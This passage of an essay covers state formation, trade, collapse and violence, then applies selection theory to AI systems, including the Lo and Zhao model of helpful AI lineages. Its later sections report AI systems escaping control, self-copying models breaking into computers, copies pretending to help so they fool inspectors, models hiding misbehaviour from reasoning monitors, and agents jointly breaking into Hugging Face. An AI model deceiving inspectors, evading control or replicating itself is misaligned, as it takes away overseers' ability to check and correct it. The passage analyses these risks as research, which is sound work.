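*S*ₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2*S*ₜ − 0.04*S*ₜ² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*H*.

Each step is a century, and adding 1 to *S* means a society about ten times larger. *A* is the harvest in tonnes per hectare, *L* is the number of years since farming began, and *H* rises from 0 to 2 when iron and cavalry arrive. In a region that harvests 1.5 tonnes per hectare and has farmed for 4,000 years, *S* settles at about 4.95 without iron and cavalry and 6.24 with them, a roughly twentyfold difference in size. Most of the rise in *S* takes place within four centuries. In the major regions of Eurasia, empires of a million square kilometres or more did appear three or four centuries after cavalry.

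The best models accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation, but much of that is because large states had usually been large a century earlier. Without data on earlier size, the models still accounted for 58 to 71 per cent.

In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) found little sign that better weapons were a result of large states rather than a cause of them. Military technology followed world population, contact between regions, and the spread of iron and horse riding, but not the size or government of individual states.

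A more serious problem is that horses and iron are also useful in peacetime. Horses carry messages, officials and goods, and iron tools improve harvests. The 2022 study itself attributes the small size of the Aztec empire to the lack of transport animals, and notes that the much larger Inca empire had llamas. Some of the apparent effect of cavalry may therefore come from better transport. Mounted warfare also spread from a single origin, so the regions it reached aren't fully independent tests. The study also measured trade crudely, partly by whether a society had marketplaces.

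In 2021 *Nature* retracted a paper on religion that used the Seshat database, after critics showed that its main result depended on treating missing information about moralizing gods as evidence that people didn't believe in them. The 2018 study of complexity also lacked about 3,700 of its 21,000 data points, but it filled the gaps with a range of plausible values. Independent checks are still scarce. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, and six of them used Seshat. Turchin himself said in *Does warfare make societies more complex?*, a news report on the 2022 study, that most archaeologists reject the war theory.

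### Trading with strangers

Wright's account of history relies more on trade, which benefits both sides without conquest. But if one party delivers goods before the other pays, the other can gain by keeping them without paying. Medieval merchants faced this problem whenever they sent cargo to an agent overseas.

The economic historian Avner Greif studied the letters of Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. He argued that these Maghribi traders kept their agents honest by sharing news and refusing, as a group, to hire anyone who had cheated one of them.

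Suppose that an agent earns 10 coins a season and has a 90 per cent chance of working another season after each one. An honest career is worth 100 coins on average. The agent could instead steal goods worth 50 coins. If the victim dismisses him but somebody else hires him next season, he can expect 50 coins now and 90 later, so cheating pays. If nobody hires him again, he gets only the 50. The threat of losing future work makes honesty more profitable as long as news of the theft has more than a 44 per cent chance of ending his career.

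Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie read the same letters and found few clear cases of a collective boycott, but many merchants who used the courts. Greif disputes their reading. The merchants could have used both boycotts and courts, since a court is useful where news travels too poorly for a boycott to work.

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from all over western Europe met at fairs in Champagne, in what is now France. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how a judge without soldiers could have kept such merchants honest. In their model, a merchant pays the judge before each deal to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. Merchants check because only those who have done so can complain to the judge if they are cheated. If a cheat refuses to pay damages, the judge records it, and merchants who check will not trade with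 him.

The real fairs relied more on force than the fairs in the model do. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the counts of Champagne guaranteed the safety of foreign merchants and ran courts that could seize a debtor's goods. The French crown took over the county in 1285 and soon began to tax and arrest some foreign merchants, which Edwards and Ogilvie think ruined the fairs.

A ruler strong enough to protect merchants can also rob them. A single merchant has little power to prevent this, because a city loses almost nothing if one trader stays away. In 1358 the German towns of the Hanseatic League forbade all their merchants to trade with Flanders until it respected their privileges, and within two years Bruges and its neighbours gave in. Merchant leagues also used their collective power to keep competitors out, so some of the cooperation among insiders harmed outsiders.

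The Seshat result on markets and money counts against the idea that states grew mainly because trade made larger ones worthwhile. It doesn't refute Wright, because trade can extend cooperation without making any state larger. The Maghribi traders, for example, dealt with people under several rulers.

### When a bandit settles down

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why a ruler might choose not to take everything. One of his examples was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord who taxed the people he controlled. They apparently still preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit whose army Feng had fought. Olson argued that a roving bandit gains nothing by leaving food behind for the next bandit, but a stationary bandit steals from the same people every year, so he gains if they produce more.

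Suppose farmers grow 100 sacks of grain if nobody taxes them, and one sack fewer for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate *t* they grow 100(1 − *t*) sacks and the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is 1/2.

| Who takes | Rate | Harvest | Takers get | Farmers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Stationary bandit | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Roving bandits, every year | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

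The stationary bandit leaves everyone better off than roving bandits do, though the farmers still lose three-quarters of what they could have had. He also has a reason to fight off other bandits and invest in the land. But since he collects half of any increase, he will spend one sack on a canal only if it adds at least two sacks to the harvest.

His restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. Once 50 sacks are in the barns, he could seize them all, but the farmers would then stop planting for him. If he has a probability *δ* of still ruling the following year, taxing yields 25/(1 − *δ*) sacks on average. This is more than 50 only when *δ* is above 1/2, so a ruler who expects to lose power soon gets more by seizing the whole harvest.

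A ruling group that also farms has more reason to limit taxes. If its members earn a quarter of all after-tax income, their best tax rate is one-third, and the harvest rises to 67 sacks. Olson argues that this is why majorities in a democracy tax less than a dictator would. However, this incentive does not protect a minority whose property the majority can take without reducing its own output.

In a 2020 paper, Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra tested Olson's idea in eastern Congo. When the price of coltan, a heavy ore that is hard to hide, rose sharply in 2000, armed groups settled at coltan mines, taxed the output and offered protection. When the price of gold rose, they didn't settle at gold mines, because miners could easily hide gold. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali argue similarly that the first states arose where people grew cereals, because tax collectors can easily find and store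 grain. The 2022 Seshat study found no support for this argument.

### Why large societies collapse

The growth of societies included many reversals. The 2018 Seshat study found declines in most of its regions, some steep, and noted that other declines don't show up because a large neighbour immediately took over the area. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that increases were still more common than decreases. In McShea's terms this looks like a driven trend, though perhaps one driven by large states absorbing small ones.

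In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, records and rules. The cheapest solutions usually come first, so each addition achieves less than the last. Suppose, for example, that spending *x* on administration brings a benefit of 20√*x*. Spending 100 brings 200, for a gain of 100. Spending 400 brings only 400, so the society is no better off than it would be with no administration, and it has nothing left for an emergency.

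Tainter's main example is Rome. Conquest paid for itself while there were rich neighbours to plunder, but afterwards the empire had to pay for its army and officials out of annual harvests. Emperors cut the silver content of the coinage from nearly 100 per cent under Augustus to a few per cent by the late 260s, and later emperors raised taxes until some peasants abandoned their land. Plague and invasion also did great damage, but Tainter replies that Rome had survived such disasters before, when it had more to spare. His explanation is hard to test because nobody can measure the return on Roman administration.

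Evidence from many states gives him some support. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the idea that problems accumulate, although quarrels among a growing elite could produce the same pattern.

Tainter also thinks a society can collapse only if it has no strong neighbours, because otherwise one of them will take it over. Competition can therefore keep societies large and complex even when their members would be better off in smaller ones. Average heights in Europe, a rough measure of childhood nutrition and health, rose in the two centuries after the western Roman empire fell.

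### Those whom larger societies absorbed

The growth of a state doesn't show how the people inside its new borders fared. Under Augustus, perhaps a fifth of the people in Italy were slaves, many of them captured in Rome's wars. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, European and American traders shipped about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and nearly 2 million died on the way. Plantations and the slave trade required cooperation among investors, sailors, insurers, and African rulers and merchants.

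Small societies also took from one another. Between about 7,000 and 5,000 years ago, men's Y chromosomes became much less diverse across large parts of the world, while DNA inherited through mothers didn't. *Cultural hitchhiking and competition between patrilineal kin groups* attributes this to fighting between clans of related men. If one clan destroyed another, a whole male line could disappear even though the women survived. A 2024 study by Léa Guyon and colleagues showed that the same pattern can arise without fighting if clans split along family lines and some have more children than others. The genetic record therefore can't establish how violent the period was.

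Inequality within societies also tended to grow. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* notes that large populations, political hierarchy and high wealth inequality often occur together.

### Has violence declined?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that violence has fallen over thousands of years, partly because states suppressed raids and feuds. In his samples, war caused around 15 per cent of deaths in societies without states, compared with about 3 per cent worldwide in the twentieth century, even when he included genocides and man-made famines.

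Pinker's early figures are the weakest part of his case. *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* reviews objections that some of his archaeological cases are duplicates or single killings, and that clear evidence of war becomes much more common only after about 8000 BC. A chapter in a Cambridge history, *origins of warfare and violence*, argues that war was common among foragers and probably killed a larger share of people in societies without rulers than in complex ones. Violence may have increased as people settled down and had more to steal, then decreased under states.

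In the Science News article *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*, the anthropologist Dean Falk argues that larger populations lose a smaller share of their people in war without being any more peaceful. Pinker replies that population size can't explain why countries in the world wars had such different death rates. Even so, people in a large state may be safer because a smaller share of them fights, so a decline in death rates wouldn't necessarily mean that states start fewer wars.

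Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb raise a different objection. A few enormous wars account for most deaths in war, so an average from the past can be far too low if the worst war hasn't happened yet. They found no evidence in about two thousand years of data that large wars had become rarer.

The decades since 1945 are weak evidence that wars on the scale of the world wars have become less likely. If such wars happen at random, once a century on average, there is a 44 per cent chance of getting through 81 years without one. That chance falls to 5 per cent only after about 300 years. Using a more careful model of wars between states, Aaron Clauset estimated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

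Pinker answers that he never claimed another world war was impossible, and that he was also writing about murder, torture and slavery. His evidence is much better on murder than on war. In western Europe the murder rate fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Cirillo and Taleb's argument is convincing about great wars, but it doesn't affect this evidence, because the fall in murder doesn't depend on a few rare events.

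States haven't clearly become gentler towards their enemies. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies and found little or no link between their complexity and how indiscriminately they killed enemies in war.

### Less taking, or larger takers?

Larger states have reduced how much the people within them take from each other. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro guessed that there were about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, and today there are about 200 countries. Most neighbours who might once have raided each other now live under the same courts and police. In the contest model, total spending on arms also falls when there are fewer rivals.

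But taking from others has also become more organised, from clans raiding the next valley to empires taxing a continent or buying slaves from another. The largest states mostly grew by conquest, and the Seshat evidence, though flawed, suggests that military advantage did more than trade to determine their size. Takers often won and then restrained smaller takers, because theft and feuding reduced what the winners could collect.

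Whether their subjects gained depended on more than the size of the state. Olson's bandit leaves farmers a quarter of what they could have produced, however many farmers he rules. They keep more if they can hide their crops, replace him or move to a neighbour who taxes less. The merchants of Champagne could take their business elsewhere when the French crown mistreated them, because Europe had several states. They could not have done so under a single world government.

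## Whether selection on AI systems would favour helping humans

Olson's bandit left his farmers enough to live on because he wanted another harvest. AI systems also depend on people, who build the data centres, supply the electricity and decide which models to run. This could lead AI systems to benefit people in the long run, depending on whether and how selection acts on the systems.

### Who decides which systems spread?

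AI systems loosely meet the conditions for selection. Developers make many versions of a model, base new ones on those that did best, and run far more copies of popular models than of unpopular ones. But humans can still control selection when these conditions are met, as farmers do by choosing which animals breed.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known early case that selection on AI systems would turn out badly for humans. He argues that companies and armies that hand more decisions to AI will outcompete more cautious ones, so the systems that spread will be those that gain influence and resist restraint. He also doubts that the usual mechanisms of cooperation would protect people. Kin selection would favour AIs that help other AIs, since they resemble one another more than they resemble humans. Reciprocity would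 weaken once people had little to offer AIs.

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry focus on who controls copying. In what they call a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and decide which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and those that copy themselves best become common. Tierra was an ecosystem in this sense, although its programs couldn't leave the simulated computer. The three think that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception. They don't claim that AI has already reached this stage, but think current research is moving towards it.

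The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks people are still firmly in control. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he and Simon Friederich argue that selection doesn't necessarily make AI selfish, because breeders can select for obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could be a grave danger. In July 2026, Boudry restated the case in "Domesticated, not feral", a short commentary on *Evolvable AI*.

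One disputed example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding programs, uses a language model to modify one of them, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the programming problems used as tests, so people still determine which programs reproduce.

Developers have less control over a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy and modify it. Online platforms may also prefer addictive models. Müller and colleagues think selection under these conditions looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without any central plan, and that an addictive AI, like a cigarette, serves its designer's aims. He is right that this isn't blind selection,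 but selection by people favours systems that serve whoever does the selecting. As cigarettes show, people can control how a product spreads without it being good for its users.

Breeding AI for intelligence may also differ from breeding animals for wool or milk. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, domestication made animals easier to control, whereas more intelligent AI systems would be better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. This comparison isn't very reassuring, because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while many newer systems write and run code on networked computers.

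### What if some escape?

Both sides would ban the release of self-copying AI, and they agree that it would be hard to eliminate once it had spread. Any imperfect attempt to stop it would favour variants that evade control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs hunting the escaped ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

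That is mainly true of parasites that depend on a single host species, which the chytrid fungus does not. Competitors don't need the species they displace, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that AI and people need some of the same resources. Boudry's comparison is therefore comforting only as long as AI depends on people.

The two sides also disagree about how close this danger is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which language models copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They accept that the models didn't evolve this ability, but think it could start an ecosystem. Boudry notes that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had spread in the wild for millions of years, while AI has never evolved without human control. AI might need much less time, however, because it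 can inherit improvements acquired during use and doesn't have to wait for random mutations.

Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* also argues that a language model that seems to deceive people has nothing at stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether the deception works. Boudry says companies retrain models that behave this way. This argument holds only if companies notice the deception, because they will probably make more copies of a model that improves its test results through undetected deception.

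In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is useful but too vague for regulators, who need measurable signs that a system has become able to evolve. Their criticism applies to both sides, since neither says how much human control is enough.

### Helping as insurance

Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would depend on people and so treat them kindly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to show that dependence isn't enough to ensure kind treatment.

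Suppose one AI lineage, meaning a family of copies with the same training and the same tendency to help, uses part of its computing power to improve public health. People become healthier and richer, and they build more data centres. But lineages that did nothing for public health can use these data centres too. The helpful lineage has given up resources it could have used to copy itself, so its share of the AI population falls. Selection can't favour helping through benefits that all lineages share, for the same reason that cooperators lose when they meet defectors as often as they meet each other.

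Helping can spread if people give something back to the copies that helped them. Lo and Zhao focus on what happens after a failure. Copies of one lineage share software, hardware and power supplies, so a single fault can stop them all. If people prefer to restore the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance, because the copies give up a little in normal times and are more likely to be restored after a disaster.

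The model divides time into cycles of training and deployment of three months to a year each. In each cycle, all copies in a lineage fail together with probability *p*. In a normal cycle, an unhelpful copy leaves *m* copies, and a helpful one leaves *m*(1 − *c*) because it uses a fraction *c* of its resources to help people. Let *f* be the share of a lineage's copies that help.

In the simplest case, people restore every helpful copy and no unhelpful ones, and the lineage can't repair itself. If each restored copy leaves *h* copies, a failure multiplies the lineage's size by *fh*, and a normal cycle multiplies it by *m*(1 − *cf*). Because growth compounds, the lineage that does best in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of these factors:

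*p* ln(*fh*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *cf*)).

This is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *cf*), which simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures happen in 2 per cent of cycles and helping uses 5 per cent of a copy's resources, selection favours lineages in which 40 per cent of copies help.

In a typical run of 100 cycles, with 98 normal cycles and two failures, a lineage that mixes helpful and unhelpful copies does best. A lineage with no helpful copies disappears at the first failure. A lineage with only helpful copies easily survives both failures but grows more slowly between them. The lineage with 40 per cent helpful copies ends up 3.4 times as large as the lineage with only helpful copies, and 3.6 times as large as one with 10 per cent.

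People will sometimes restore the wrong copies, and a lineage may be able to repair some of its own. Let *s* be the accuracy of targeting, so that people restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *k* be the lineage's capacity to repair itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to repair it. If *s* is above 1/2, the favoured share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*k*/(2*s* − 1),

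or zero if this is negative, and it can't exceed 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for unhelpful copies that people restore by mistake, and the third for repairs that the lineage can make without people. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, the formula gives these results.

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, as a share of human repair | Share of helpful copies |
|---|---|---|
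| 100% | none | 40% |
| 90% | none | 28% |
| 77% | none | 0% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 100% | 41% | 0% |

Helping can therefore disappear well before AI can do without people. The two problems also make each other worse, as the fifth row shows.

Rewards in normal times can encourage helping much more than insurance can. Suppose people also give copies they judge helpful extra resources worth a fraction *B* of what an unhelpful copy earns in a normal cycle. Selection then favours helping by every copy if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*, a condition that resembles Hamilton's rule with 2*s* − 1 in place of relatedness. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of about 6 per cent would cover a 5 per cent loss. Customers already provide something like this reward, but they pay for what is useful to them, which may harm other people.

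### When the favoured share is too small

Selection favours the share of helpful copies that makes the AI lineage grow fastest, which may be less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that each helpful copy increases human population growth by an amount *b* and each unhelpful one reduces it by *d*, and that both effects become stronger as AI copies become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to AI's influence, people eventually need *fb* to be greater than (1 − *f*)*d*, or

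*f* > *d*/(*b* + *d*).

If an unhelpful copy does as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than half of the copies must help, so 40 per cent isn't enough. If it does twice as much harm, more than two-thirds must help. The requirement is lower if AI's influence levels off, because human population growth can then make up for some of the harm.

In the model, when too few copies help humans, whether the human population survives depends on whether AI lineages can repair themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population restores fewer copies after each failure. AI then becomes rarer and does less harm, which keeps the human population from falling to zero. If AI can recover from failures and outgrow people without their help, the human population eventually falls to zero.

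Luck can decide the outcome in between. In one version of the model, a larger human population can restore more copies, which favours more helping, but AI may become too abundant before enough copies help. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52 per cent of them the helpful share became large enough within ten human generations. During the first human generation, AI failed five times in one run where people survived and only once in another where they died out. More failures gave the human population time to grow before AI became too influential.

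### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage that gains from helping may later find a more efficient way to recover from failures. Suppose targeting is perfect, and using 5 per cent of the lineage's resources for backups and spare hardware restores more copies after a failure than people would restore in return for help. Selection then favours the backups, and helping stops completely.

The incentive to help humans can also fade without any new technology. If people can make only a limited number of repairs, each copy gets fewer as the AI population grows. If the population can keep growing without human repairs, helping eventually disappears permanently.

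People may also stop rewarding the systems that help them. Checking which ones helped takes effort, while everyone may enjoy the benefits of helpful AI. Those who leave the checking to others then do better, just as people who leave punishment to others do. If those who check get some of the benefit for themselves, checking can spread, but only once enough people do it to make AI more helpful. Lo and Zhao model checking as a heritable human trait, which is a poor description of how people would respond within a few decades. Governments and companies can pay inspectors, though someone still has to be willing to fund them.

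People can also penalise unhelpful systems directly by limiting how many copies of them run. Suppose that helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, escaping human control reduces it by 20 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Genuinely helpful copies then spread fastest only if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is weaker, openly unhelpful copies spread fastest. If it is stronger, copies that only pretend to help spread fastest, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful ones by mistake.

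This result depends on the assumption that pretending always fools the inspectors. If they caught pretenders as often as they wrongly punished helpful copies, genuine helping would beat pretending at any penalty. Tests that are easier to fool than to pass honestly are therefore a greater danger than harsh penalties. There is already some evidence of this problem in a 2025 study, cited by Lo and Zhao, in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

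Controls that work may have no lasting effect once people lift them. If people then restored helpful and unhelpful copies equally often, a fully helpful lineage that gave up 5 per cent of its growth each cycle would shrink relative to an unhelpful one. After 50 normal cycles, or about one human generation at two cycles a year, the ratio of the helpful lineage's size to the unhelpful one's would be about 8 per cent of its starting value.

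### How much depends on the assumptions

Lo and Zhao assume that copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help, so some are always helping when a failure comes. But copies of the same model may behave alike. If they did, then with the same rates of failure and loss and no self-repair, lineages that always help would beat those that never help at 95 per cent targeting accuracy but lose to them at 90 per cent. The decline in the table would be sudden rather than gradual, and a small drop in people's ability to recognise helpful systems could let the lineages that never help win.

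The model also treats humanity as a single population. But a company or government that owns an AI system might restore it because it served the owner well, even if it harmed everyone else. Accurate targeting would then favour loyalty to owners, whether or not this helped humanity.

Nobody knows the real values of *p*, *c*, *s* or *k*, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. The AI systems in the model don't plan ahead, but a system that understood why people restored it might help them until it no longer needed them. The argument about shared benefits relies on fewer of these details and is a strong reason not to expect dependence alone to keep AI helpful.

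### Cooperation among AI systems

AI systems might also cooperate with each other, which could help or harm people. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether groups of language-model agents would develop cooperation over generations. In each round of their game, one agent could give resources to another, which received double the amount given. Agents could see how their partner had recently treated others, so generosity could bring a good reputation. After each generation, the half of the agents with the most resources survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

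Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over ten generations and ended up much richer on average than agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, the Claude groups did better still, but the other two didn't. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Since all three models played under the same rules, the differences must have come partly from their training, which gave each model the tendencies that selection started from.

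In 2025, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran evolutionary tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with language models playing against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted to how long games were likely to last. OpenAI's models cooperated much more, even in a tournament where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Defection is the better choice under the usual payoffs when another round is that unlikely. OpenAI's models did very badly in that tournament, so selection there worked against the more cooperative models.

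Reasoning at length before answering doesn't necessarily make a model more cooperative. In a 2025 study by Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado, agents could keep points or contribute them to a fund that benefited the whole group. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed 20 per cent. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models often took advantage of others' contributions in a similar game that allowed punishment.

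Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The games also leave out people who could gain or lose from what the agents do. Cooperation among AIs can harm outsiders. Lo and Zhao recount an example from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part together in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

### People and AI as one organism

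Selection would more strongly favour AI systems that help their users if those systems could spread only when their users reproduced. The virus that could pass only to its host's descendants evolved to do less harm for this reason. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a society that gives each child an AI device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Some combinations of people and AI would then leave more descendants than others, and children would inherit both genes and algorithms, so selection could act on the combination.

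Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence could eventually turn people and AI into a single unit of selection. People in such a unit might provide energy and reproduction, while AI managed the information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists signs that Rainey and Hochberg already see, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers.

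Rainey's 2026 paper *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes three ways this might begin. A lasting AI system that doesn't reproduce could change which people have children, though it wouldn't create a new organism. AI lineages that reproduce separately from people could form partnerships with them, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Or children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the earlier proposal.

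Companies might provide another route. They compete, but they don't usually produce close copies of themselves. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, somebody could copy that system and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble the original, and competition could then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects that such companies would select and keep people who complied with the AI's routines.

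People are still far from any such transition. They can have children without AI, so they don't meet West and colleagues' condition that members must be unable to reproduce outside the group. If most families used the same few models, there would also be little inherited variation for selection to act on. Lo and Zhao estimate 25 to 120 AI cycles per human generation, so a family's AI could change many times before the next child was born. Families would pass down their AI only if something stopped them from replacing it with a better model from elsewhere. Companies seem the more plausible case, since they can copy software and replace workers without waiting a human generation.

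If a transition did happen, having created AI wouldn't guarantee people control. Rainey thinks people could end up like the bacteria that became mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg says such a change wouldn't necessarily be threatening, because earlier transitions also involved a loss of autonomy and produced more complex and stable organisation. But the people inside a more stable whole may not be better off. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, so the merger was good for their fitness, and people could likewise become more numerous while losing most of their say over how they live.

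## What long competition among AIs would do to values

Mitochondria presumably had no values to lose when they became parts of larger cells. People care about much besides how many of them there are, and some AI systems might too. If such systems competed for a very long time, selection would also act on what they cared about, and values that diverted resources from growth might disappear.

### A rich society with nobody in it

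In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how this could happen without any catastrophe or loss of complexity. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has already led to minds, knowledge and wealth. Bostrom replies that past progress may have been luck, and that the trend could reverse even if it wasn't.

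Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload can rent an arithmetic module instead of maintaining its own ability to add, then a module for language, and eventually one that makes its personal decisions. More efficient rivals outcompete uploads that prefer to do these things themselves. Minds like ours may be efficient only because of the limits of neurons. If so, the result could be an economy of specialised modules that is richer and more intricate than anything today but contains no conscious beings. Bostrom compares such modules to corporations and states, which people usually value only for what they do for people. He wouldn't regret conscious machines replacing biological humans.

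In his second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship because the tendencies behind them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but these tendencies may not always help.

Bostrom thinks people have escaped this fate so far because they are out of balance with their surroundings. Most couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and children take years to grow up, so the economy has grown faster than the population. But software can copy itself almost instantly. If the population doubled every month while the economy doubled in a year, average income would fall by a factor of about 2,000 that year, unless scarcity stopped the copying first. Anything that didn't pay for itself would then be hard to afford.

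Play and art might survive as advertising. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and a witty poem may show something similar about a poet. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much. Many such displays exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need. An auditor could inspect a system directly and certify its abilities, much as a lender today prefers to see bank statements rather than an expensive watch. Some displays are also pure waste, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies.

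Bostrom also distinguishes two ways that agents that value things besides growth might lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive as a shrinking fraction of the whole. Suppose they start with half of all wealth and grow by 2 per cent a year while their rivals grow by 3. After 200 years they own only 12 per cent, but they are 52 times richer than when they started. They have been defeated only if their rivals can take what they have, and Bostrom doubts that the slower-growing agents could protect themselves forever.

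He claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule out either scenario, which is hard to dispute. The part about consciousness is more uncertain, because competition can remove consciousness only if a system can do the same work as efficiently without it, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

### Did competition produce kindness?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful answer in a talk in San Diego in December 2025. He was responding to Alexander's essay, in which competition eliminates everything that doesn't help a competitor. Millidge points out that human values came out of fierce competition, so anyone who thinks such competition destroys values like ours has to explain where ours came from.

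Millidge's own explanation is that a group whose members work together can defeat individuals who fight one another, so selection favoured feelings that hold groups together. Friendship makes people help each other in trouble, anger makes them punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Play and curiosity are useful in a different way, because they lead animals to try new things. Millidge sees versions of all these drives in other mammals. Human societies later built on them with ideas such as duty, justice and liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. He thinks societies of AIs might arrive at similar ideas. Language models also have a head start, since they learn from human writing and already understand these ideas well.

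Alexander thought spare resources protect what people value. Millidge thinks this slack mostly lets traits drift at random, and that random changes seldom produce anything anyone would value.

Millidge also cites the variety of plankton to show that many types can survive harsh competition. Frequency-dependent selection helps rare species, and no species can be good at everything, because energy used for one ability isn't available for another. This is a good answer to the fear that all AIs would become identical, but it doesn't show that any of them would be kind.

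Millidge is right that competition doesn't always destroy values like ours, but one species is very little evidence of how often it produces them. People also judge the result by standards that the same process gave them, so they would probably have approved of much of it however it had turned out. One reader of the talk suggested that evolution could have given tool-using omnivores social instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Human evolution also produced traits other than kindness. In Choi and Bowles's model, generosity within groups spread together with hostility to outsiders.

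### Would AIs meet the conditions?

Cooperation evolves only in some circumstances, and Millidge lists six conditions for it to produce values like ours. He doubts that AIs would meet all of them. AIs could fail to meet some of the conditions because they are too good at what those conditions require.

One condition is that many agents have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain anyone who tries to dictate to the rest. AI systems could differ in ability far more than people do, and a system that obtains more chips can run more copies of itself. Millidge answers that a system stronger than any single rival may still be far weaker than all its rivals combined. For example, a system three times as strong as each of its nine rivals is weaker than any four of them together. This may protect AIs from one another, but it does little for people if they are so much weaker than AIs that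 no coalition needs them.

The parties must also be able to gain from each other. People want many things at different times, so they can usually find something to trade. Millidge worries that an AI that wants only paper clips and another that wants only staples would have fewer opportunities to trade. This worry seems overstated, because both would need steel, electricity and protection from war, and they could share a factory.

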